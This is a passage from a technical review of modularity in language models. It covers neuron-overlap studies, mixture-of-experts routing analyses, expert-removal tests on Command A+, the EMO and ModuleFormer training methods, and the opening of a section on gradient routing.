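| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

At the 5% cut-off, tasks in different domains overlap almost as much as tasks in the same domain. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but random sets of this size would overlap by only 2.6%. Most of the 10.2% overlap therefore comes from less important neurons that the tasks really do share. Hanna and colleagues kept adding edges until a circuit reached 85% faithfulness, so they probably included many more of these shared, less important parts. Nobody has confirmed this by applying a much stricter cut-off to their circuits.

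Both teams tested whether the choice of measure affects the result. Hanna and colleagues found little division when they measured overlap and a clearer one when they measured cross-task faithfulness. Han and colleagues found a division with both overlap and ablation. It remained when they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of patching them, but the losses were much smaller. In the model they used for this check, patching the neurons for a physical reasoning task lowered scores on other physical tasks by 14.9 points. Replacing the activations with averages lowered those scores by only 1.8 points, and scores in other domains by 0.6. The neurons are still somewhat selective, but the model can mostly work without the information they carry, perhaps because other neurons carry it too.

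The evidence on whether model size affects this separation is incomplete. Among the six large models, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap did not rise steadily with size. It was 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, as high as 5.9 at 32 billion, and 4.3 at 123 billion. GPT-2 had a weaker division, but it couldn't do the reasoning tasks. The models with 2 to 8 billion parameters could do most of their assigned tasks and scored at least 86% on every formal one, so lack of ability can't explain the low overlap between formal tasks. Running all 46 tasks on models of that size would show whether size matters. Instruction tuning is another untested difference, although both teams cite evidence that it leaves most circuits intact.

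The choice of tasks probably matters, but no one has tested how much. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 features of English grammar in seven models and found that different types of agreement use the same units. A mechanism for agreement could therefore account for much of the overlap between language tasks in the larger models, even if those models have no module for grammar as a whole. Some of the formal reasoning tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words.

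The studies also used different reasoning tasks. Tracking objects and recalling capitals make up most of Hanna and colleagues' functional group, but neither is one of the four domains in the larger study. Hanna and colleagues found high overlaps within narrower groups, which suggests that "functional" was too broad a category. But sums and comparing years did not overlap especially strongly, although both involve reasoning about numbers.

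**What counts as a neuron.** Han and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit inside a feedforward network. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with "neurons", they meant the entries of a component's output vector. Every hidden unit can contribute to every entry. Suppose one hidden unit is active only for grammar and has the output vector (1, 1), and another is active only for arithmetic and has the output vector (1, −1). Each hidden unit is specialised, but both entries of the network's output carry information about both grammar and arithmetic.

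This shows how a clear division between hidden units could disappear in the outputs, but not that it does in real models. Hanna and colleagues also required each circuit to connect the input to the answer, while Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token, which misses computation at earlier tokens. These explanations will remain conjecture until someone applies both methods to the same models and tasks.

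## What experts specialise in when nobody assigns them jobs

Unlike a dense model, a mixture of experts is already divided into parts, and a record of its routing shows which experts ran on each token. Several teams have studied models whose experts had no assigned subjects, inferring each expert's job from the text that the router sends to it. They disagree about what the experts learn. Removing experts is a harder test of whether they are specialised modules, and in the one large model where researchers tried it systematically, most of the apparent modules failed the test.

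### One token through the layer

As in FlexOlmo, the router scores each expert by the dot product of the token's vector *x* with a vector *wᵢ* belonging to that expert, *rᵢ* = *wᵢ*·*x*. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = exp(*rᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*rⱼ*)

The layer runs only the *k* experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

*y* = Σ *pᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts

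Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *k* is 2, only the top two experts run, and the output is 0.64 *E*₁(*x*) + 0.24 *E*₂(*x*). Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. Many models also have a shared expert that runs on every token. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer has no special connection with expert 3 in the next.

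### How load balancing scatters a document

Load balancing, the penalty that keeps a router from relying on a few experts, goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the modern form of the layer. A common version today is

penalty = *N* Σ *fᵢ* *Pᵢ*

where *N* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the share of tokens sent to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the expert's average weight. With four experts and one chosen per token, even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Sending every token to one expert with full weight gives 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

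The penalty also depends on which tokens are counted together. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and one processor may hold only a few documents. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software calculates the penalty on each processor separately and averages the results. Suppose one processor has a computer program whose tokens go equally to experts 1 and 2, and another has a history article of the same length whose tokens go equally to experts 3 and 4. Across both documents, the four experts receive equal numbers of tokens, and the penalty is 1. But on each processor it is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2. Training can reduce it to 1 by spreading each document over all four experts, which removes the division by subject.

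When Qiu and colleagues counted tokens across many processors, experts began to differ by subject. Many now ran on more than 20% of the maths tokens, whereas before, no expert had run on more than 15% of the tokens in either maths or code. A 15-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 48.1 to 54.3. Counting more tokens could have explained the improvement, so they also tried counting only small random samples of tokens from the whole batch. A smaller model did almost as well with these samples as with the full count, which means that the improvement came from the variety of documents.

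Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a possible mathematical explanation. In a simplified setting, where each token's vector is a shared part plus an individual part, they prove that balancing pushes the router to give the shared part the same score for every expert. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the shared part has effectively no influence on routing. If all the tokens come from one program, the shared part may encode that they are code.

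### Words, tasks or unrelated topics

On one account, experts mostly specialise in kinds of words. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture of experts to compare with EMO, and grouped 1.2 million tokens by which experts the router favoured. The groups matched categories such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names, so the tokens of a single document were scattered across many groups. Balancing expert use separately on each processor probably isn't the whole cause of this specialisation, because this model seems to have used balancing across processors too. With only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, the model scored more than 10 percentage points lower on exam questions.

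Which experts a model uses depends on context as well as the word itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context. The first layer used mostly the same experts both times, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts do narrow tasks, some concerned with form and others with meaning. They showed a language model 20 passages where an expert contributed most to the residual stream, and asked for a one-sentence description of what the expert does. One expert in OLMoE, a small open mixture of experts, closes brackets in LaTeX typesetting code. Another completes chemical names, and an expert in a Qwen3 model responds to Iran's administrative geography. They tested each description by having a language model use it to separate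 ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts promote the words their descriptions predict. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on "the" and raise the probability of "room". The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so almost any expert that runs will be in the top eight. They did not remove any experts, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needs them.

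The evidence against broad subject experts is weaker. In tests that divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of related words, experts in late layers looked much more specialised with the finer groups. Some of this increase is automatic, because finer groups can reveal differences that coarse groups average out. Even an expert for all of biology would probably score higher with 5,000 groups than with 10.

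A description based on an expert's strongest activity could also miss its other jobs. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. In both models they tested, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for random sorting. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

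Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert specialises in many small, unrelated topics. They would expect an expert with one coherent domain to cover a single group, which is too strict because a broad subject such as medicine could cover several of the 50 groups. Still, 11 groups is closer to chance than to one, and no coherent subject includes both C directives and herbs. Superposition may explain such combinations, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference.

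In a stricter test by Lasy and colleagues, descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored only 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, while descriptions based on the autoencoder's features scored 0.60 and 0.49. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones above 0.8, because the share of active passages affects the score. Answering "active" every time scores 0.67 when half the passages are active, but only 0.26 when 15% are, as in the stricter test. The two accounts are compatible, since an expert could have one prominent task and many minor ones. But a short label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" shouldn't be taken as a full description of what an expert does.

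### Why the patterns are hard to interpret

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing by how a model arranges its token vectors. Since an expert's score is *wᵢ*·*x*, two tokens with nearly identical vectors must get nearly identical scores. This held in all five models they examined. Tokens with very different vectors sometimes went to the same experts, so the abstract's claim that similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" for similar routing is too strong. The argument doesn't establish what experts specialise in, because a model could arrange its vectors by word, task or subject.

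They doubt that people can easily interpret the result. They compared which experts processed solutions that many models had written to 30 competition maths questions. Solutions to the same question by two different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different questions did. The way a solution is written therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the question does. However, every question was about maths, so this doesn't show that maths and history use the same experts.

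Routing can also change when a model starts generating text. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to process a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon. The routing patterns diverged once it began to answer the question, so a study of prompts alone would have missed the difference.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating an expert as one unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored individual neurons in six models by how much each contributed to the layer's output, then kept the top 6.25% for each of nine kinds of text, such as medical questions or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Experts generally contained neurons for several kinds of text, but in unequal numbers. For any one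 kind, 13% to 23% of the experts held most of the neurons specific to it, and the router sent more of that text to those experts.

This explains how an expert can favour a subject without being used only for it. But the neurons may not be specific to subjects. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks with the same kind of content shared only 35% of their top neurons, so task format mattered a great deal. The scores also include the router's weights, so part of their link with routing is built in. A weaker link remained after Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran.

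### The test on Command A+

The clearest separation in routing is between languages and subjects. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched four models for experts that ran at least 30 percentage points more often on a language other than English, or on maths or medicine, than on general English text. No expert met the condition for both a language and a subject. The researchers see this as striking support for Mahowald and colleagues' division between formal and functional competence. The result is less striking given the high threshold, which would have excluded experts with milder preferences for both.

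They also increased the router's scores for middle-layer experts that the models used for maths in English. This raised average maths scores in ten other languages by 1.4 to 2.6 points. These experts evidently help with maths, but the result doesn't show that the models can do other tasks without them.

Salomone and colleagues, of the research group Transformer Lab, tested that directly on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of which are active on each token. Each layer has 128 experts, eight of which run on each token, plus a shared expert. For each of six categories (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, maths, code and general reasoning), they picked the 16 experts that ran disproportionately often on that kind of text. They registered these groups and their expected roles before removing any experts, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

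They then switched off each group and compared the damage with that from switching off about ten random groups of 16. They measured damage by the model's accuracy on test questions and its loss on problem text, correct solutions, and ordinary text in each language. For languages, they used both translated passages and separate Wikipedia articles.

The basic rule for selectivity uses the random threshold and the one-third limit described earlier. A more conservative version uses 95% confidence intervals. The low end of the damage to the group's own category must exceed the random threshold, and the high end of the worst damage elsewhere must be less than a third of that low end. These are the main results, given as increases in loss:

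| Group removed | Own category | Threshold from random groups | Worst effect elsewhere | Basic rule | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | Fail | Fail |
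| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic group passed both rules. Removing it made the model about six times more uncertain about the next token in Arabic. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easy to separate because it has its own script and vocabulary. That can't be a complete explanation, since Chinese also has its own script and vocabulary but failed.

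Spanish passed the basic rule by only 0.002, and the result depended on the texts. Removing the Spanish experts had a selective effect on the translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles it also damaged Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic groups shared two experts, but the researchers did not test whether those two caused the damage.

For maths, the result depended on the measure. Removing the maths experts seemed to harm maths selectively when measured by the loss on correct solutions, although the confidence intervals were too wide to satisfy the conservative rule. When the model had to solve problems, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on maths and by 11 on a general exam. The maths experts may therefore contribute to reasoning that both tests require. But the maths test had only 25 questions, so the 16-point drop means four fewer correct answers.

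The code experts showed nearly the opposite pattern. Removing them had no effect on accuracy across 60 programming problems, but it increased the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 and on maths problems by 0.62. These experts clearly help to process code. Sixty problems are too few to establish that the model can program equally well without them.

To check their method, Salomone and colleagues applied it to a Qwen3 model in which Bandarkar and colleagues had found separate experts for languages and subjects. In Qwen3, the experts most used for two languages had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. The method can therefore detect separated routing, but the reported Qwen3 results cover only routing and don't show whether the model's groups would have passed the removal test.

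The main experiments used a compressed version of Command A+ that stores expert weights in four bits. The uncompressed model gave nearly the same results, with Arabic again the only group to pass the conservative rule. Spanish, which had passed the basic rule in the compressed model, failed it in the uncompressed one by only 0.015.

This is good evidence that a preference in routing doesn't guarantee a module, but it comes from one model, so it tells us little about how common modules are in others. The test also had no negative control, such as a model known to have no modules, so we don't know how often it would find a module where none exists. The choice of groups may also have hidden some real modules. Salomone and colleagues seem to have removed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. If so, each group probably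 included many irrelevant experts, and choosing experts separately in each layer might give cleaner results.

### Readable experts in a small model

Single experts can have clear effects in at least some designs. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert detects one direction in the incoming vector and adds one direction to the output. Comparing the output direction with the model's vocabulary shows which words the expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes names of European capitals.

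Blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of time words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because only a few of the 1,024 experts run at a time, so a random one will seldom be among them. In a better test, replacing the output direction of a place-name expert lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change it on control prompts.

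Ternovtsii and Bilak show that an expert can have an identifiable job that affects the model's output. But each of their experts is essentially a single neuron, while an expert in a large model contains many. Even with experts this small, they judged only about 15% to be clear specialists and about 65% to be moderately mixed. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, mainly because the router seldom activated them on the test prompts.

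### What routing alone can establish

An expert that runs often may still be unimportant. In Command A+, removing up to 32 of the experts most widely shared across categories lowered accuracy on a general exam by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether activity predicts importance in three smaller models. For each test, they ranked the active experts at 200 tokens by a general statistic, such as how often each one runs or how large its activations usually are, then compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked expert. None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer reliably predicted which removal would do more damage.

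Even the router's weight for the particular token was a useful guide only in the last layer of OLMoE, and the effect there was small. Redundancy probably explains much of this. In the earlier OLMoE layers that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of the eight active experts from a layer hardly changed the average loss. Two hundred tokens are too few to rule out weak relationships, and removing one expert at one token is a different test from removing a whole group. In Command A+, the maths and Arabic groups had the strongest routing preferences and were among the groups that mattered for their own categories, but only the Arabic group was reliably selective.

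Two experts can receive similar information and process it differently, so similar inputs don't prove that experts are interchangeable. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) found that experts in six models receive vectors that lie in heavily overlapping directions. Yet in three of those models, running additional chosen experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

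An expert that the router skips adds nothing to that layer's output for that token, though it may have affected earlier tokens whose information attention carries forward. If an expert never runs on maths, it isn't part of how the model does maths. An expert that runs mostly on maths is a good candidate for a maths module, but the routing record can't show that the model needs it for maths, or that the model can do everything else without it.

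## Inducing modules by making each document share experts

Ordinary training does not encourage a mixture of experts to send the tokens of one document to the same experts, and load balancing can spread them apart. Wang and colleagues trained EMO, released in May 2026, by restricting all the tokens of a document to experts from the same limited pool. Unlike FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX, this method does not require documents labeled by subject, so the modularity is induced. The finished model can answer exam questions on one subject using a quarter of its experts, with a loss of only about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of removing those experts, so it is still unclear whether they form a module.

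### ModuleFormer

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had already tried to get specialised parts from unlabelled text. Their model divides both the feedforward networks and the attention heads into modules, and training tries to minimise

average *H*(module | token) − *H*(module)

*H* is entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly over the options and zero when one option has all of it. The first term falls as the router becomes more certain about each token. The second grows as the model uses its modules more equally. With four modules, the objective's lowest possible value is 0 − ln 4 ≈ −1.39. A router reaches it by sending each token to one module with certainty and giving every module a quarter of the tokens. The value is the same whether the router sorts tokens by topic or by part of speech, so the objective rewards specialisation without favouring the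 kind that would make a module useful for one subject.

Shen and colleagues found that expert use differed more between kinds of text than with a standard balancing penalty. They then fine-tuned the model on 15 billion tokens of Python code, with another penalty that concentrated the computation in fewer modules. Afterwards they could delete 40% to 50% of the parameters without lowering its score on a set of programming problems. But they compared this with deleting whole layers, not with deleting experts from a standard mixture, so the experiment doesn't show that their training objective made the model easier to prune. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than a standard mixture and became much worse when fewer than 40% of its experts were kept.

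Shen and colleagues also added modules to a finished model. They inserted new experts, froze the old ones, and trained on Vietnamese text alone. On a test of factual knowledge, the Vietnamese score rose from 58.4 to 68.0. The English score fell from 80.9 to 74.5 even though the old experts had not changed, apparently because the router sent some English tokens to the new ones. A penalty that discouraged this reduced the English loss to 2.2 points, but it also reduced the Vietnamese gain to 4.6.

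### One document through EMO's router

EMO has a standard mixture-of-experts layer with one shared expert. Its training rule changes only how the router chooses among the other experts. For a document of *T* tokens, each layer does the following:

1. The router gives every expert *i* a weight *pₜ*(*i*) for each token *t*, as usual.
2. It averages each expert's weights over the document: *a*(*i*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ *pₜ*(*i*).
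3. The *d* experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. For each token, experts outside the pool get a weight of zero. The weights of those inside are rescaled to add up to 1: *qₜ*(*i*) = *pₜ*(*i*) / Σⱼ *pₜ*(*j*), where the sum covers the pool.
5. The *k* experts with the largest *qₜ*(*i*) process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by *qₜ*(*i*), and then adds the shared expert's output.

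Suppose a document consists of three tokens, "The patient recovered", and the layer has four experts, a pool of two (*d* = 2) and one choice per token (*k* = 1):

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Standard choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4 | 1 |
| patient | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| recovered | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
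| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 | | |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. "The" would have gone to expert 4, but now it can only go to expert 1 or 2, for which its weights are 0.30 and 0.15. Rescaling turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, so "The" goes to expert 1, whose output is multiplied by 0.67.

If expert 4 had been specialising in words like "the", it would no longer receive them from documents whose pool excludes it, and expert 1 would have to learn to handle "the" in medical text. Each pool has to handle all the text in its documents, including the grammar. The rule therefore favours a division by topic over one between language and reasoning. The rule doesn't apply to the attention layers or the shared expert, so they could still hold grammar that every topic needs.

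The average also includes tokens that come later in the document, so during training the experts available to an early token depend slightly on text the model has not reached yet. The model doesn't have this information when it generates new text.

### Balancing across documents and varying the pool

The pool rule conflicts with the common practice of balancing load separately on each processor, which spreads each document's tokens across many experts. When Wang and colleagues combined the two, training was unstable, with sudden spikes in gradient size. They switched to balancing load across all the processors, as in *Demons in the Detail*. They compared only stability, so the comparison doesn't show how modular EMO would have become with load balanced separately on each processor.

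Training with a fixed pool size caused a different problem. In trial runs on 130 billion tokens, a model that always trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6 on MMLU when it kept 32 experts for each subject, but only 33.6 when it had all of them, because it had adapted to one pool size. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the pool size *d* at random for each document, from eight (the number of experts that run on each token) to the full set. A model trained this way scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all of them. With only eight, it scored 33.7, compared with 29.6 for the model trained with a fixed pool size.

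They also say the shared expert improves performance, but the evidence is mixed. With pools of 32, adding it raised the full model's MMLU score from 31.9 to 33.6 but slightly lowered the score at every smaller size before fine-tuning.

### What the rule costs the full model

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard mixture with the same design on the same trillion tokens. They then gave both another 50 billion tokens of annealing, a final phase in which the learning rate falls towards zero. Each model has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active on a token, and 128 experts per layer, counting the shared one. These are the scores with every expert available, along with those from a shorter run:

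| Training tokens | Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five generative tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | Standard | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| | EMO | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 130 billion | Standard | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| | EMO | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

The generative tests require the model to write an answer, for example to a question about a passage, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching the standard model. Most of the gaps are small, but EMO scores lower on the same four measures in both runs, which is hard to attribute to chance. On the generative tests it scores 1.8 points lower in both runs. The 1.9-point gap on GSM8K means that EMO solved about 14% fewer of the school maths problems than the standard model did. Both mixtures scored far higher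 than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, which scored 33.0 on MMLU after 130 billion tokens.

### Keeping only the experts for one subject

To make a smaller model for a subject such as law, Wang and colleagues ran EMO on sample questions from that subject, ranked the experts in each layer by their average router weight, and kept only the highest-ranked. The smaller model still runs eight experts per token, so it needs less memory than the full model but about as much computation.

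Keeping 25% of the experts cost EMO about 1 point on average, and keeping 12.5% cost about 3. The same cuts cost the standard model about 10 and 15 points. These are EMO's scores without further training:

| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

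Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU because each question has four options. EMO with 16 experts scores 14.9 points above that, compared with 17.8 for the full model, so it keeps 84% of the full model's advantage over guessing. Losing 15 points would leave the standard model barely above guessing.

Some sample answers show the same difference. In one problem, the model must work out what Tom pays in a year for four $15 car washes a month. With 32 experts, EMO correctly answered $720, while the standard model gave only the monthly cost, $60. With eight experts, EMO also gave $60, while the standard model wrote a long string of meaningless numbers.

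Random subsets of experts soon fell to the level of guessing, but the choice of selection method otherwise mattered much less. Easy-EP, a method that takes more compute, gave similar results for EMO, and a single sample question was often enough to choose the experts if the prompt included a few worked examples. For the standard model, Easy-EP helped while many experts remained but didn't prevent the steep decline. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that the useful groups have to form during training and that a better search won't find them afterwards.

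A standard mixture-of-experts model can be pruned without losing much performance if the pruning removes individual neurons instead of whole experts. Zhou and colleagues did this with six models, choosing which neurons to remove so as to preserve ability across several domains. With 75% of the neurons left, the models kept an average of 91% to 98% of their original performance. EMO kept about 97% of its MMLU score with a quarter of its experts, but it needed a different quarter for each subject. The models and tests differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

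Wang and colleagues left the catch-all category "other" out of their MMLU and MMLU-Pro averages. In the 130-billion-token runs, EMO's subsets of 32 and eight experts did worse in this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they matched or beat those models on average across the named subjects. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that abilities are localised in groups of experts. That is plausible, but it also means that a subset is a poor substitute for the full model when users can't predict what they will ask.

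### Grouping by topic

Wang and colleagues grouped EMO's tokens by their router weights, as they did for the standard model, using the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents. They had Claude Code describe each of the 32 clusters. EMO's clusters were topics such as US politics, news reporting, and film and music, rather than kinds of words. In an example from Ai2, the institute that released EMO, nearly all the tokens of a health article fall into a health cluster in EMO, while the standard model's largest cluster for the same article is possessives and definite articles.

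The tokens of one document end up together, as expected, because the rule trains EMO to do this. Different documents about health also use similar experts, which is more informative because the rule never indicates that two documents share a topic. In a larger analysis that supports this result, Wang and colleagues took 20 million web pages in 24 topics, averaged the router weights for each topic, and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns of use. Most pairs of topics scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers, and related topics were more similar than unrelated ones.

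EMO settles on a topic quickly. The first tokens of documents form their own cluster, since the model has no context yet. By the second token, the router has usually moved to a pattern that often lasts for the rest of the document.

### Adding the rule late, and replacing experts

Most existing mixtures of experts were pretrained without the pool rule, so it would be useful if developers could add it afterwards. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after its trillion tokens and applied the rule only during the 50 billion tokens of annealing, less than 5% of the total. On MMLU, this annealed model scored 42.3 with all its experts, 38.8 with 32 and 35.4 with 16. Keeping only 32 experts, a quarter of the total, lowered its score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and more than 10 for the standard model. On GSM8K, the annealed model scored higher than EMO when both used all their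 experts (13.0 against 12.0) but lower when both used 16 (9.9 against 12.2).

The late version does worse in most of the comparisons, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the rule works best when applied from the start of training. Still, applying it in a short final phase removed most of the performance loss from using only a quarter of the experts. The standard model may already have contained much of the necessary specialisation, with a router that scattered it, or the experts may have changed quickly during annealing. Comparing the experts' weights before and after annealing would help distinguish these explanations.

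If the groups are separable, developers might also be able to improve one without retraining the rest. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues extracted a subset of 32 experts from EMO, fine-tuned it, and put the experts back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the fine-tuned subset on its own, possibly because its router can still send tokens to the other 96 experts, which were not fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues describe the result in two sentences, without giving scores or mentioning whether the model got worse at other subjects. The effect on other subjects matters more for modularity than the size of the improvement, because updating the biology experts should not make the model worse at history.

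### Whether the subsets are modules

The subset tests show that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but they don't directly show that other abilities would survive if that group were deleted. However, if history questions need only their own 32 experts, then deleting the maths experts should do history little harm, as long as the two groups share no experts.

The categories may well share some experts. MMLU has 16 named categories, and 16 groups of 32 make 512 places for 128 experts, so an average expert belongs to about four groups. Even with groups of 16, the average is two. It is also unclear how much maths performance would fall without its preferred experts, since the remaining 96 might partly replace them. Random subsets did badly, but the best of the remaining experts could do better than a random selection.

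The removal test that Salomone and colleagues ran on Command A+ would settle much of this. EMO and its matched standard model are both public, so researchers could run the test on each and see whether the training rule changes the result. Using several kinds of task would be important, because Wang and colleagues chose experts for each MMLU subject using the same kind of multiple-choice questions they tested on. Zhou and colleagues found that task format affects which neurons matter, so EMO's "economics" experts could be partly specialized for answering multiple-choice questions on economics, rather than for the subject itself.

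A group's topic label also reveals little about what each expert in the group does. Lasy and colleagues attribute the unrelated topics within standard experts to both superposition and load balancing over small batches. EMO changes the load balancing, but its rule doesn't restrict which documents may share an expert, so one expert could be in the pools for both football reports and tax law. The token clusters wouldn't reveal this, because they group tokens, not experts. Lasy and colleagues' method could, but they applied it to standard mixtures, and Zhou and colleagues did the same with their own method.

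EMO is also small and solves 12% of GSM8K, so it can't be used to test whether difficult reasoning would fit into a subset of experts. Hard problems also often draw on several subjects at once, as the questions in the "other" category do collectively. In *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, a talk at the ICLR machine learning conference, Min presented ModMoE, which also learns topic-based experts without labels. Min is one of EMO's three creators and the descriptions are very similar, so ModMoE is probably the same project under another name rather than an independent replication.

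Frontier models also go through long post-training, including instruction fine-tuning, which could blur the groups. Zhou and colleagues' results on three families of standard mixtures are mildly reassuring. The ranking of neurons by importance kept shifting between checkpoints in pretraining, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but hardly changed in post-training, where the correlations were above 0.99. If EMO's experts behave the same way, groups that form in pretraining should largely survive.

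## Inducing modules by controlling which parameters learn from which data

In EMO, the router determines which documents share experts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed having people make that choice instead. Developers label some of the training data, and each example's label determines which parameters it can update. So far, the method has mainly been used for safety. For example, a developer might confine knowledge of virology to one part of a network, delete that part from the public version, and keep it in a version for a vaccine laboratory.

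In GRAM, the most thoroughly tested version, deleting a module removes about as much knowledge as leaving the labelled text out of training, with little effect on anything else. These parts are modules in the sense used here, but people choose their functions in advance, so the method closely resembles architectural modularity. Unlike FlexOlmo, it trains the whole network together, and the training rule has to keep the parts distinct.

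### One training step

Suppose a network has a shared core and one added module for virology, each a single weight. Its output for an input *x* is (*c* + *m*)*x*, where the core weight *c* is 0.5 and the module weight *m* is 0.1. For a virology example with an input of 2 and a correct output of 2, the network gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the error is 0.8.

With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent on half the squared error adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 to each weight, so half of the improvement is in the core. If the developer deletes the module, the output is 0.66 × 2 = 1.32, closer to the right answer than the core's earlier output of 1.0. With gradient routing, both weights still contribute to the output, but only *m* changes, to 0.26. The full network now outputs 1.52, while the core alone still outputs 1.0.

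In a real network, training works out the gradients backwards from the loss *L*. The gradient at a node *v* is a sum over the later nodes *u* that read from it, and gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α that depends on the example:

∂*L*/∂*v* = Σ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ (∂*L*/∂*u*)(∂*u*/∂*v*)

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks learning along that connection. The prediction itself doesn't change.

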